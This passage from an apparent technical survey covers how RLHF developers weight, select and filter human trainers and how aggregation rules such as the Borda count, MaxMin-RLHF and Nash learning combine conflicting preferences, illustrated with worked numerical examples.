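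The benefits are much smaller on data from real people. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, used the same formula with signed weights to rank fixed sets of items. In one dataset, 4,091 crowdworkers had made about 250,000 judgements of which of two faces was older. When the model estimated each worker's reliability, it ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.01% for the plain Bradley–Terry model. The dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed easy test questions, which left less room for improvement. On a smaller dataset about the difficulty of reading passages, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 69.6%.

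The benefit was much clearer when Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers to the face data. When spammers made up as much as 44% of the workforce, methods that estimated reliability held up well, while the plain model got substantially worse. But in simulations with no opposed workers and few comparisons, estimating reliability did slightly worse than ignoring it, because having more numbers to estimate added noise. Trust weights are therefore most useful when the developer has a lot of feedback per person and good reason to suspect some of it is bad.

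### Weighting annotators when training language models

Two recent methods use trust estimates to train language models. Cao and colleagues assign each trainer an accuracy and each label a probability of being correct. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate how often each trainer says A, B or "tie" for each of those three possible true answers. Both teams applied their methods to DPO, which needs no separate reward model, and tested them on MultiPref, which has 227 annotators. An AI judge compared the resulting models' answers with those of a fixed reference model, with a correction for length.

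| | Cao and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about a label | The policy's own estimate of which answer is better | Other trainers' labels for the same pair |
| Effect on training | Doubtful labels count partly for the other answer | Likely ties drop out, and contested pairs count less |
| Win rate, ordinary DPO | 36.7% | 35.6% |
| Win rate with trust estimates | 41.1% | 38.3% |

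Both teams used the same base model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but trained it with different settings, so the table does not show which method is better. With a stronger base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Huang and colleagues' method raised the win rate by only about one point on this test and lowered it by about one point on a harder one.

In Cao and colleagues' method, the probability that a label is correct combines the trainer's accuracy, η, with the policy's estimate, p, that the chosen answer really is better:

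probability that the label is correct = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

If a trainer is 80% accurate but the policy gives the chosen answer a 30% chance of being better, the label is correct with probability 0.24 / 0.38, or 63%. Training then pushes the policy towards the chosen answer with weight 0.63 and towards the other with weight 0.37. The trainer's new estimated accuracy is the average probability that their labels are correct.

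This calculation treats the policy as a partial answer key. Cao and colleagues proved that the calculation recovers each trainer's true accuracy if the policy's probabilities are already perfectly calibrated. In tests with artificial errors, the estimates stayed close to the truth. But if the policy has a confident false belief, the trainers who try to correct it will look unreliable. The researchers acknowledge that the method could fail if the starting model is badly misaligned, though they did not see this happen.

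It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from knowing who gave each label, since much of it may come from doubting individual labels. Cao and colleagues got their largest gain in length-corrected win rate, from 28.5% to 35.5%, on a dataset with no trainer identities, where they treated all the labels as one person's. Huang and colleagues found gains on HelpSteer2, which has no identities either, by using each label's position in the list as a stand-in for the person.

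Even when a dataset identifies its trainers, some have given too few labels for a stable reliability score. On MultiPref, Huang and colleagues traced scores below 0.4 mainly to these trainers. A developer should keep a new trainer's score close to the average until there is enough evidence to change it.

### Filtering out hostile users

A public chatbot attracts some users who deliberately give bad feedback. The developer can remove suspicious messages one at a time or judge each user by everything they have sent. Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta compared these options in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022). They trained a small classifier to recognise unsafe messages, using labels from simulated users. Half of these users were honest "helpers" and half were "trolls" who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. Each user contributed about ten messages.

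To find bad labels, the researchers split the data into parts, trained a classifier on all but one part, and compared its predictions with the users' labels in the remaining part. They then removed individual labels that differed from the predictions, all labels from users who disagreed with the predictions too often, or both.

| Treatment | Errors on a clean test |
|---|---|
| No filtering | 31% |
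| Remove suspicious users | 23% |
| Remove suspicious messages | 19% |
| Remove both | 12% |
| Remove exactly the wrong labels | 8% |

A user's history helps because several odd labels from the same person are much stronger evidence of trolling than one. Suppose the classifier disagrees with 10% of a helper's labels and 80% of a troll's. A rule that removes anyone it disagrees with on at least five of ten labels would remove more than 99% of trolls and about one helper in 600. Removing users alone did worse than removing messages because it also discarded the trolls' correct labels, and the classifier had only 200 examples to learn from.

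The filters failed against trolls who sent only subtly unsafe messages and labelled them all as safe. The error rate was 21% with no filtering and 28% when the researchers removed both users and messages. The data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages, so the classifier had nothing to check them against. Filtering also raised the error rate from 4% to 5% when every user was honest.

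Ju and colleagues repeated part of the comparison on 527 real messages to Meta's public chatbot BlenderBot 3, where crowdworkers had judged which messages were poor responses. They again identified the poor ones more accurately when they took the sender's other messages into account. This test covered the quality of users' messages, not the labels they gave, so it supports the case for user histories only indirectly.

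### When a minority looks unreliable

Most of these methods infer accuracy from agreement, either with other trainers or with a model that learned from them. People who sincerely want something different therefore score badly. If seven out of ten trainers always prefer brief answers and three always prefer long ones, a reward model that weights them equally learns from a 70–30 split. TriTrust-PBRL would give the three a negative trust weight and count their choices in reverse, so that all ten appear to want brief answers. Hosseini and colleagues themselves warn that negative trust makes sense only if everyone shares the same underlying aim.

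Studies of human labels suggest that the danger is real. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested three established spammer-detection methods on subjective tasks. With most of them, removing more annotators reduced the variety of opinions without making the method better at removing spammers. The methods look for people whose answers seem random, but spammers, who may click the same button every time, were often less random than genuine annotators.

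*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) looked at a dataset in which annotators labelled online posts as hateful, offensive or normal and highlighted the words behind their choice. The highlights of annotators who chose different labels overlapped just as much as those of annotators who agreed, with scores of 0.59 and 0.57 on a scale where 1 means identical. If careless reading had caused the disagreements, annotators who disagreed should have highlighted different words, so the overlap is evidence against inattention as the main cause. However, two people can notice the same words and one can still misunderstand the post.

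Discarding contested comparisons is less drastic than reversing them, but it also removes minority views. Huang and colleagues say their estimate of the "true" preference is only a statistical summary and does not imply that one answer is objectively correct. But their method treats 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties and drops them, compared with 12% under simple averaging. Some of those pairs probably reflect the differences in taste that Zhang and colleagues found in the same dataset.

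*NUTMEG* estimates reliability and group preferences together by allowing each subgroup of annotators its own correct answer and scoring people against their own group. In simulations, its estimates of competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values and were about as good for the minority as for the majority. Its estimates of the minority's answers were less accurate, because the minority supplied a quarter as much data, and they got worse as spam increased. When few people from a group label each item, it is hard to tell a shared view from a careless answer.

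The developer also has to know who belongs to which group. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) forms the groups by clustering annotators whose labels tend to agree. This avoids asking people about their background, but a coordinated group of trolls would form a cluster too.

A simpler safeguard is to measure reliability only on questions with known answers and use the resulting weights everywhere else. This keeps trainers' tastes from lowering their reliability scores. If the three trainers who like long answers spot factual errors as well as the other seven do, all ten keep the same weight and the split stays at 70–30. Only preventing trust weights from going below zero would still leave the three with no influence. A troll can still answer the test questions honestly and misbehave elsewhere, and someone who is good at checking facts may be careless about tone.

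## Choosing which trainer to ask or follow

Trust weights describe how reliable each trainer has been, but someone still has to choose who judges the next comparison. Developers choose annotators in very different ways, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) found that their technical reports often explain these choices only partly or not at all.

A system may have to choose which trainer to ask for a judgement, or which to follow when several have already given conflicting advice. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) adds that the developer may also choose between a person and a language model, and may pick a particular annotator to represent a minority.

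### When a question is worth its cost

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) describes the problem of choosing which trainer to ask as a "Hidden Utility Bandit". In an ordinary bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. In the hidden version, the agent sees the result of each choice but has to learn from trainers how good that result is.

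Their example is a program that recommends AI conferences to a doctoral student. Each day it either recommends a conference, from which the student reads a paper, or asks a professor which of two kinds of paper is more relevant. The program doesn't know how relevant each kind is or what mix of papers each conference publishes. It does know how accurate each professor is and the fee, if any, for a question. Asking also uses up the day, so the student reads nothing.

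Suppose 80% of papers at the ICLR conference are applied and the rest are theory, while 20% of papers at the ICML conference are applied and the rest present benchmarks. Benchmark papers have a relevance of 5 and theory papers 1. If applied papers have a relevance of 8, the average relevance is 6.6 at ICLR and 5.6 at ICML. If they have a relevance of 6, the averages are 5.0 at ICLR and 5.2 at ICML.

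If both cases are equally likely, the program should recommend ICLR, which averages 5.8 a day. Knowing which case is true would raise the average to 5.9. Even if a single question would settle this, giving up a day to ask it would increase the total only if at least 60 days are left.

Freedman and colleagues' method, Active Teacher Selection, does this kind of calculation for longer plans. The agent keeps a probability for each combination of relevance scores and conference mixes, and updates these probabilities after every paper or answer. Before each step, it simulates many sequences of recommendations and questions, counting later rewards slightly less than earlier ones. It then takes the step with the highest average total reward.

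The researchers tested the method on 20 versions of the conference problem, with 1,000 steps in each run. One professor answered at random, one nearly at random, and one was almost always right. Active Teacher Selection earned the highest reward and learned the relevance scores most accurately. An agent that decided when to ask but got its answer from a randomly chosen professor usually failed to identify the best conference.

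So choosing the trainer clearly helps when only one in three knows much. The test is weaker evidence for the benefit of choosing when to ask, because the rival methods, which asked questions only during the first 50, 100 or 200 steps, also relied on the nearly random professor. Given the relevance scores above, that professor would prefer an applied paper to a benchmark paper only 50.7% of the time.

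In a second simulation, the options were COVID-19 vaccines and the "trainers" were medical tests, from a $1.20 symptom survey to a $62 laboratory test. Active Teacher Selection found the best vaccine with few tests. But a program that vaccinated people at random earned slightly more reward because it paid for no tests. Asking a trainer is therefore sometimes not worth the cost unless the developer also values knowing which option is best.

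These problems were small enough for the agent to list the possible scores, which is impossible for a language model's responses. Freedman and colleagues also assume that all trainers want the same thing. They warn that estimates of trainers' accuracy may be related to seniority, education or culture, in which case the system would consult some groups too rarely.

### Why a noisier trainer can be more informative

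In the conference example, applied papers are more relevant than benchmark papers in both cases, and the program has to estimate by how much. A perfectly accurate professor chooses the applied paper every time, however large the gap is, so their answers don't help. The program can instead estimate the gap from how often a less accurate professor chooses the benchmark paper, because under the Bradley–Terry model mistakes become rarer as the gap grows. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) used this to decide whom to ask in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*.

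They describe each trainer by a number β, which multiplies the score gap just as the trust weight does in TriTrust-PBRL but is never negative. If p is the resulting chance that the trainer picks the better response, the information that one comparison gives about the size of the gap is

information = β² × p × (1 − p)

The typical error in the estimated gap is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. The table compares a careful trainer (β = 5) with a noisy one (β = 1).

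| True gap | Careful trainer picks the better response | Noisy trainer picks the better response | Information from careful trainer | Information from noisy trainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 73% | 55% | 4.9 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 99.3% | 73% | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 99.995% | 88% | 0.001 | 0.10 |

If the true gap is 2, we could estimate it to within about 0.3 from 100 comparisons by the noisy trainer. The careful trainer would almost certainly make no mistakes in 100 comparisons, so we couldn't tell a gap of 2 from a gap of 10. But if the gap is 0.2, the careful trainer provides about 20 times as much information as the noisy one. For any given pair, the formula's value is highest for a trainer who picks the better response about 92% of the time.

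Accurate trainers are also more useful when the developer doesn't yet know which response is better. Barnett and colleagues therefore calculate, for each trainer, the reward model's likely error after one more answer, and ask the trainer for whom it is smallest. They tested this with 21 simulated trainers, with β from 0 to 4, who compared restaurants on cleanliness, spiciness and vegan options. Over 100 questions, the method chose accurate trainers at first and noisier ones later, and it learned the reward model more accurately than always asking the most accurate trainer or choosing one at random.

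Very noisy trainers are still of little use. The nearly random professor would choose the applied paper 50.7% of the time if its relevance were 8 and 50.2% if it were 6. Telling these rates apart reliably would take about 40,000 questions.

Barnett and colleagues also assume that the developer knows each trainer's β, since the developer can infer only β times the gap from the choices alone. How often a trainer makes mistakes has to depend on the size of the gap. If someone clicks the wrong button on 10% of all comparisons, regardless of difficulty, the developer can't use those mistakes to estimate any gap.

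### Choosing the question and the trainer together

Barnett and colleagues chose the trainer but drew the questions at random. They also gave each trainer the same β on every topic, which is a common assumption according to Liu and colleagues' survey. The method in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) picks the question and the trainer together, and it lets a trainer's β vary by topic. A lawyer, for example, can have a high β on legal questions and a low one on music.

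The method uses a criterion from statistics called D-optimal design. Suppose the reward model scores each response on two features, brevity and accuracy, by multiplying each by a weight for how much it matters and adding the results. The developer wants to estimate the two weights. On a graph with one weight on each axis, the pairs of weights that fit the feedback well form an ellipse. D-optimal design chooses the question and trainer expected to shrink the ellipse's area the most. With more than two features, it shrinks the volume of the corresponding shape.

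In practice, the method maximises the determinant of a table of the information collected so far. If the comparisons so far contain 8 units of information about brevity and 2 about accuracy, and none of them mixes the two, the determinant is 8 × 2 = 16. Asking one trainer about brevity would add 2 units and raise the determinant to 10 × 2 = 20. Asking another trainer about accuracy would add only 1 unit but raise the determinant to 8 × 3 = 24, because less is known about accuracy. The developer therefore asks about accuracy, which shrinks the area of the ellipse by 18%, compared with 11% for the brevity question.

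Liu, Shi and Sun proved that the trainer with the highest β is not always the best choice under this criterion either. They conclude that people other than lawyers should also judge answers to legal questions. That goes further than the proof, which shows only that a noisier trainer can help measure the size of a gap, not that people without legal training notice anything lawyers miss.

They tested the method in a simulation with 20 trainers and five topics, and on PRISM, the dataset of scored chatbot replies. For PRISM, they used each reward model to pick one reply to every prompt and looked up the score people had given it.

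| What the method chooses | Error in the reward model, simulation | Average human score of chosen replies, PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.30 | 68.7 |
| Trainer only | 2.16 | 69.3 |
| Question only | 1.48 | 68.4 |
| Both | 1.25 | 69.7 |

Choosing both was best in each test, but on PRISM it gained only one point out of 100 over choosing at random. The gain fell to half a point when the method selected comparisons in batches of 100 instead of 50. Larger batches are much faster to compute. In the simulation, choosing comparisons one at a time took 1,001 seconds, and choosing them in batches of 100 took 18 seconds.

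The 14 PRISM "trainers" were also groups of annotators, not individuals. A group with unusual tastes would have a low β even if its members were careful. To fit the model, the researchers had to assume that every group was equally reliable on one of the 22 topics. Errors in β may matter less for deciding whom to ask than for interpreting the answers. In another simulation, the researchers added errors of up to 3 to β values between 0 and 2 while the method was choosing questions and trainers, and it still worked well. But all the errors were upward, so the simulation did not test the effect of underestimating a trainer's β.

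### Learning whom to follow in each situation

When several trainers recommend different actions, an agent can follow one and see what happens. Most research on this uses games and simulated robots, and the advice usually comes from other programs, called "teachers" below to distinguish them from human trainers.

*Two-level Q-learning* (Li, Wei and Kudenko, 2019) describes an early method that keeps two tables. One estimates the long-run reward from each action in each situation, and the other records how far to trust each teacher in that situation. The agent usually follows the most trusted teacher, but 10% of the time it picks a teacher at random. After acting, it updates the action's estimated value and sets the trust score of every teacher who recommended that action to the same value.

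Suppose one teacher recommends turning right at a junction and two recommend going straight on. If turning right has an estimated value of 0.4 and going straight on 0.2, the first teacher has a trust score of 0.4 at that junction and the other two have 0.2 each. The agent therefore follows the first teacher, despite the majority. The trust table also includes the agent, with a score equal to the value of the best action it has learned. Once it has learned a better action than any teacher recommends, it stops following them.

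Li and colleagues divided a maze into three areas and gave each teacher expertise in one. A teacher recommended the best move 90% of the time in its own area and a random move elsewhere. The agent learned faster than both an agent without teachers and one that chose between conflicting recommendations according to how many teachers supported each. Adding teachers improved the results even though it created more conflicts. The method also beat both alternatives in the video game Pong, where the advice was based on the play of a person and a simple program.

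Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning from Multiple Independent Advisors in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that the trust score assumes the agent makes its own decisions after taking the teacher's advice once. Early in training those decisions are poor, so even an excellent teacher can look bad. They also note that finding the best teacher through random trials may take a long time.

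Their version estimates what would happen if the agent kept following the same teacher. It also relies on majority support at first and on the best individual teacher later:

vote for an action = highest value among its supporters + (sum of its other supporters' values) / number of visits to this situation

Suppose two teachers with values of 4 recommend one action, and a teacher with a value of 6 recommends another. On the first visit, the pair's action wins by 8 to 6. By the fourth visit, the pair's combined vote has fallen to 5, and the better teacher's action wins. The agent also follows teachers less over time and eventually stops, so it can recover from bad advice.

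These methods are harder to apply to a chatbot. They need a reward from the task itself and repeated visits to the same situation, but a chatbot rarely sees the same prompt twice and has no score for how good its answer was. A developer could group prompts by topic and test each trainer on questions with known answers on each topic.

### Conservative bias

A poor selection rule can make an agent keep following one teacher for reasons unrelated to the quality of its advice. In *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning* (Mesto and Cruz, 2025), a learner had to reach a fixed square on a grid with advice from five teachers, each trained on the same task under different rewards. The "high reward" teacher received 100 points for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 per step, while the "conservative" teacher received 5 points and lost 0.05 per step. The learner always chose the teacher with the highest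 total reward so far.

Over 1,250 runs, learners chose the conservative teacher 93.16% of the time, the high-reward teacher 1.49%, and the other three teachers 5.35% combined. Mesto and Cruz interpret this as a preference for consistency over high rewards, and suggest it could make robots safer. They explain that learners fail often at first, so teachers with small step penalties build up better totals and get chosen more, which improves their totals further.

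The selection rule adds up rewards regardless of how much they vary, so the experiment does not show a preference for consistency. Small penalties can't fully explain the learners' choices either, because learners rarely chose another teacher whose step penalty of only 0.01 and goal reward of 10 were both better than the conservative teacher's. The teachers had also trained from different starting squares and with different amounts of random exploration, which may have affected their advice.

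A more likely cause is that, under this rule, the learner never deliberately tries other teachers. If all totals start at zero and only the chosen teacher's total changes, the learner switches to an untried teacher when the current one's total falls below zero. But as long as a teacher's total is positive, the learner doesn't try those still at zero, however good they are.

In a separate experiment, Mesto and Cruz also measured how good advice has to be. The goal moved every ten attempts, and the learner always consulted the teacher that specialised in the current goal. They varied the teacher's availability (the chance that it gave advice at a given step) and its accuracy (the chance that the advice was right).

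| Availability and accuracy | Average reward | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| No teachers | −15.83 | 18.1% |
| Both 20% | −14.85 | 18.1% |
| Both 60% | 0.45 | 52.3% |
| Both 100% | 9.23 | 85.0% |

Learning failed when either availability or accuracy was below 60%, and accuracy mattered more. The researchers tested values only in steps of 20 percentage points, so the thresholds could be anywhere between 40% and 60%.

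These figures are not a general minimum for human trainers, because the wrong advice was always the worst possible move, whereas a person's mistakes are often harmless. The learner also followed all advice and never learned to ignore a bad teacher. Yamagata and colleagues' Pac-Man agent, which did estimate its trainer's accuracy, could learn even from one who was usually wrong.

### Switching too readily and settling too early

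Switching frequently between trainers does harm when each piece of advice depends on what came before. If one editor is arranging a report by theme and another by date, either plan can work, but alternating between them produces a muddle. Asking different people for separate comparisons is less risky, because no judgement depends on another.

Kurenkov, Mandlekar and colleagues (2019), in *AC-Teach*, studied this problem with simulated robots whose teachers could undo one another's progress. At each step, every teacher proposes an action and so does the learner. The method estimates the value of each proposal and how uncertain that value is. It then draws one plausible value at random for each proposal and selects the highest, a technique called Thompson sampling. If the selected proposal comes from a different source than the last action, the learner switches only if the chance that it is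 better is at least

0.6 × 0.99^(steps since the last switch)

Suppose the current teacher's proposal has an estimated value of 5.0 and another teacher's has 5.2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that the second is better is about 56%, which is too low for the learner to switch at first. If the estimates stay the same and the second proposal keeps being selected, the learner switches after eight more steps, when the required chance has fallen to 55%. Lowering the required chance stops the learner from staying with one teacher for too long.

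The margin helped in two of the three tasks, picking up a block and sweeping a block with a hook. It made no difference when the robot only had to visit four corners in order. Kurenkov and colleagues suggest that it helped with the blocks partly because a bad switch could push the block away.

A margin also makes a bad first choice harder to reverse, so the developer needs to give each trainer a minimum number of trials before comparing them. Suppose one trainer is right 80% of the time and another 60%. After one test question each, with ties decided by a coin toss, the developer would choose the worse trainer 40% of the time. This falls to about 8% after 20 questions each, and to about 1% after 50.

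Even after these trials, the developer should occasionally consult trainers other than the current favourite. Thompson sampling does this automatically, and tries trainers more often when little is known about them. Suppose the favourite has an estimated accuracy of 80%, give or take 3 points, and a newcomer has 70%, give or take 15. The newcomer would get about a quarter of the questions. If the newcomer's estimated accuracy stayed at 70% but the uncertainty fell to 3 points, they would get about 1%.

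Choosing a trainer at random a fixed share of the time, such as the 10% in Li and colleagues' method, is simpler. It performs worse once the estimates of trainers' reliability are precise, but it makes it easier to notice when an unreliable trainer has improved.

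## Combining conflicting preferences into one training target

Trainers may want different things when the model can do only one of them, such as answer a risky question or refuse it. The developer then needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many trainers' preferences into one training target. Pooling everyone's comparisons is one such rule, which developers often use without deliberately choosing it. Voting theorists have compared aggregation rules since the 18th century.

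### What pooled training does

Suppose 60% of trainers rank response A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A. A would win a majority vote against either B or C, because 60% of trainers prefer it to both. But if the developer collects equal numbers of comparisons for each pair and fits the Bradley–Terry model, B gets the highest score.

| Response | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
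|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | 0 |

The fitted scores rank the responses by average win rate, a voting rule known as the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this for RLHF, and Halpern and colleagues trace the mathematics back to a 1929 paper on tournament results. At the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate equals its observed one, since otherwise changing its score would improve the fit. A higher score means a higher predicted average, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by observed win rate.

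In this example, the reward model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, although 60% of trainers prefer A. If the reference model gives the three responses equal probability and τ is 0.1, the trained policy outputs B 95% of the time.

The winner also depends on which responses the trainers compare. If the developer draws both responses in each comparison at random from the policy, B comes first only while C makes up more than 20% of the policy's output. One round of training with τ = 1 cuts C from 33% to 11%. If the next comparisons are drawn from the new policy, A comes first, even though the trainers' preferences have not changed.

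Paraphrases can change the result in the same way. Suppose response X beats each of Y and Z 60% of the time, while Y beats Z 75% of the time. X's average win rate is 0.6 and Y's is 0.575. If the developer adds a paraphrase of Z that trainers judge just like the original, X stays at 0.6 but Y rises to 0.63 and takes the lead. Language models produce many such near-duplicates. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues, which gives less weight to responses that have many close neighbours. The two copies of Z would then count as roughly one response and X would lead again, but the developer still has to define what counts as close.

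Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model. Halpern and colleagues explain that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. A then comes first with two wins, ahead of B with one, so a step that looks like routine data cleaning changes the winner.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) also cites Xiao and colleagues, who found that RLHF does follow the majority when a single evaluator labels each comparison. Every pair then has a clear winner in the data, though only one person chose it.

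### When the Borda count helps and when it harms

Whether B is the right choice depends on how much each group cares. Suppose trainers in the 60% group would give A 10 points, B 6 and C 0, while those in the 40% group would give B 10, C 5 and A 0. B averages 7.6 points and A only 6, so B is a good compromise. Suppose instead that the 60% group would give A 10, B 1 and C 0, and the 40% group would give B 10, C 9 and A 8. A then averages 9.2 and B 4.6, so A is better. Both cases produce the same comparisons and the same fitted scores, because each group ranks the three options in the same order in both.

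Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average rewards from such comparisons, however many there are. They also found that pooled training gets this order right when trainers' rewards for every response vary around the average in the same way, as random errors might. It can get the order wrong when a response matters far more to some people than to others.

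Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most users come from high-income families and slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Pooled training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which saves most users a little time but seriously harms the students who need the money. The Borda count measures how high each trainer ranks a response, so it gives too little weight to very large benefits and harms. They add that favouring whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too.

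*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same pattern of preferences with five people and three colours, and calls it counterintuitive that the majority's favourite colour loses under the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count tends to select a response that few people strongly object to, which can be what a developer wants on a divisive topic. Critics usually say that it rewards bland answers.

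### Preference cycles

In the example so far, the majorities at least agree on an order, with A over B over C. With three equal groups, they may not:

- Group 1 ranks A over B over C.
- Group 2 ranks B over C over A.
- Group 3 ranks C over A over B.

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each majority is two thirds, and together they form a preference cycle. Each trainer's preferences are consistent, so better instructions or more careful annotators would not remove the cycle.

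Each of the three responses has an average win rate of one half, so the Bradley–Terry model gives them the same score and predicts a 50–50 split on every pair. A tiny imbalance in group sizes then decides which response the policy favors. If group 1 grows to 34% of trainers and the others shrink to 33%, A's average win rate becomes 0.505, B's 0.5 and C's 0.495. With a weak enough penalty, the policy will almost always produce A, although 66% of trainers prefer C to A. Repeated training on cyclic preferences can also make a policy oscillate.

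Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that some reward model can match every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. Having no cycle isn't enough in practice. In the 60–40 example, scores that follow every majority exist, but Bradley–Terry training doesn't find them.

They also studied how often cycles arise if each trainer's ranking is a random draw, with some rankings more likely than others. With at least three trainers, as the number of responses grows, the chance of a cycle somewhere among them approaches certainty very quickly, and the chance that one response beats all others by majority shrinks towards zero. With three trainers, that second chance falls roughly tenfold when the number of responses rises a hundredfold.

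Cycles are much less likely in small sets of responses. If three trainers rank three responses at random, only 12 of the 216 combinations, or 5.6%, contain a cycle. Real trainers also share many opinions, such as a dislike of false answers, which should make cycles rarer. A cycle among mediocre responses also matters little if everyone prefers another response. So the proof makes cycles plausible on open-ended prompts, but developers need real rankings to find out how common they are.

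### Five rules applied to the same trainers

A developer who knows each group's rewards can choose the aggregation rule deliberately. The table applies five rules to the trainers from the 60–40 example. The larger group values A at 10, B at 6 and C at 0, while the smaller group values A at 0, B at 10 and C at 5. The table leaves out the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

| Rule | Resulting policy | Reward of the 60% group | Reward of the 40% group | Average reward |
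|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average reward | B always | 6.0 | 10.0 | 7.6 |
| Best result for the worst-off group | A 29%, B 71% | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| A random trainer's favourite | A 60%, B 40% | 8.4 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| No other policy beats it on average | A always | 10.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 |
| Highest median reward | A always | 10.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 |

**Average reward.** The developer maximises

sum over trainers of (trainer's weight × trainer's average reward from the policy)

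with weights that add up to one. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, justify this with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If a society's preferences obey the standard axioms for choices under uncertainty, and the society is indifferent whenever all its members are, then it must be maximising a weighted sum of their individual rewards. The theorem doesn't determine the weights.

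This rule accounts for how much people care, so the developer has to measure that on a common scale. Fitting a separate Bradley–Terry model to each trainer gives a rough scale, but a trainer who answers more consistently gets larger score gaps and so appears to care more. A careful trainer would then have more influence than a careless one with the same tastes.

Maximising the average can also leave some people badly off, so Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to limit the harm to any person or group. Standard optimisation methods can still solve the problem with these limits when rewards are a weighted sum of known features of a response. In the example, the developer could maximise the average while guaranteeing each group at least 6.5 points. The policy would then choose A 12.5% of the time and B otherwise. The larger group would get 6.5 points, the smaller one 8.75, and the average would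 fall only from 7.6 to 7.4.

**The worst-off group.** The method in Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), *MaxMin-RLHF*, chooses the policy that maximises

lowest average reward of any group − τ × distance from the reference model

One method first sorts trainers into groups. The developer starts with several reward models, assigns each trainer to the model that best predicts their choices, refits each model to the trainers assigned to it, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Then, at each step of policy training, the developer finds the group with the lowest reward and updates the policy to raise that group's reward.

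Chakraborty and colleagues tested what happens to a minority without such protection. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with conflicting preferences, trained a single reward model on both, and measured how often it predicted each group's choices.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 : 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
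| 6 : 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 : 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Even with a two-to-one ratio of majority to minority data, the model predicted the minority's choices no better than a coin toss. The researchers also proved a lower bound on the minority's loss under a single reward model. The bound rises as the minority's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the data shrinks.

The researchers then trained Tulu2-7B, an open language model, and GPT-4 judged its answers against the original model's from each group's point of view. On the same pair of groups, MaxMin-RLHF won 57.5% and 60% of the time. Ordinary RLHF on a 10:1 mix won 55.1% for the majority and 45.1% for the minority. But MaxMin-RLHF was trained on equal groups, so the fairer comparison is with ordinary RLHF on equal groups, which won 56% and 52%. The test used only 50 prompts, so gaps of a few points could be due to chance.

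Protecting the worst-off group can leave everyone else much worse off, because the rule doesn't account for group size. If the smaller group in the example shrank from 40% of trainers to 4%, the policy would not change and the average would stay at 7.1, while always choosing A would raise it to 9.6. The result also depends on how the developer draws the groups, and a group that dislikes every possible answer could control the policy.

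**A policy that no other beats on average.** In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) replace the reward model with a preference model. It takes two responses and estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. The goal is the policy π that maximises

lowest value, over all rival policies π′, of the chance that π's response beats π′'s response

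This solution is a Nash equilibrium, an idea from game theory. Two policies compete for the trainers' approval, and no rival wins more than half the time against the best policy. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that the solution matches maximal lotteries, an old voting rule that picks a winner at random with carefully chosen probabilities.

In the three-group cycle, the solution is to produce A, B and C a third of the time each. If the policy always produced A, a rival could win two thirds of the time by producing C. The mixture also changes smoothly as the group sizes change. With groups of 34%, 33% and 33%, it becomes 34% A, 32% B and 34% C, whereas the policy trained on a reward model switches entirely to A. Adding exact copies of a response doesn't change the total probability of that answer, though Halpern and colleagues warn that adding near-copies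 can.

To train a language model this way, Munos and colleagues generate one response from the current policy and another from a blend of the current and initial policies. The first response's reward is its probability of being preferred to the second, as estimated by the preference model. Because the preference model takes both responses as input, its estimates depend much less on which other responses were in the training data than a reward model's scores do.

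This kind of training, which Liu and colleagues present as a way to preserve minority preferences, does so only in some cases. They proved that the unpenalised solution mixes several responses if and only if no single response beats all others by majority. When one response does beat all others, the policy always produces it, so the smaller group in the 60–40 example never gets the answer it prefers. Even when the policy mixes responses, the proportions reflect the sizes of the majorities and may not match how many people want each answer.

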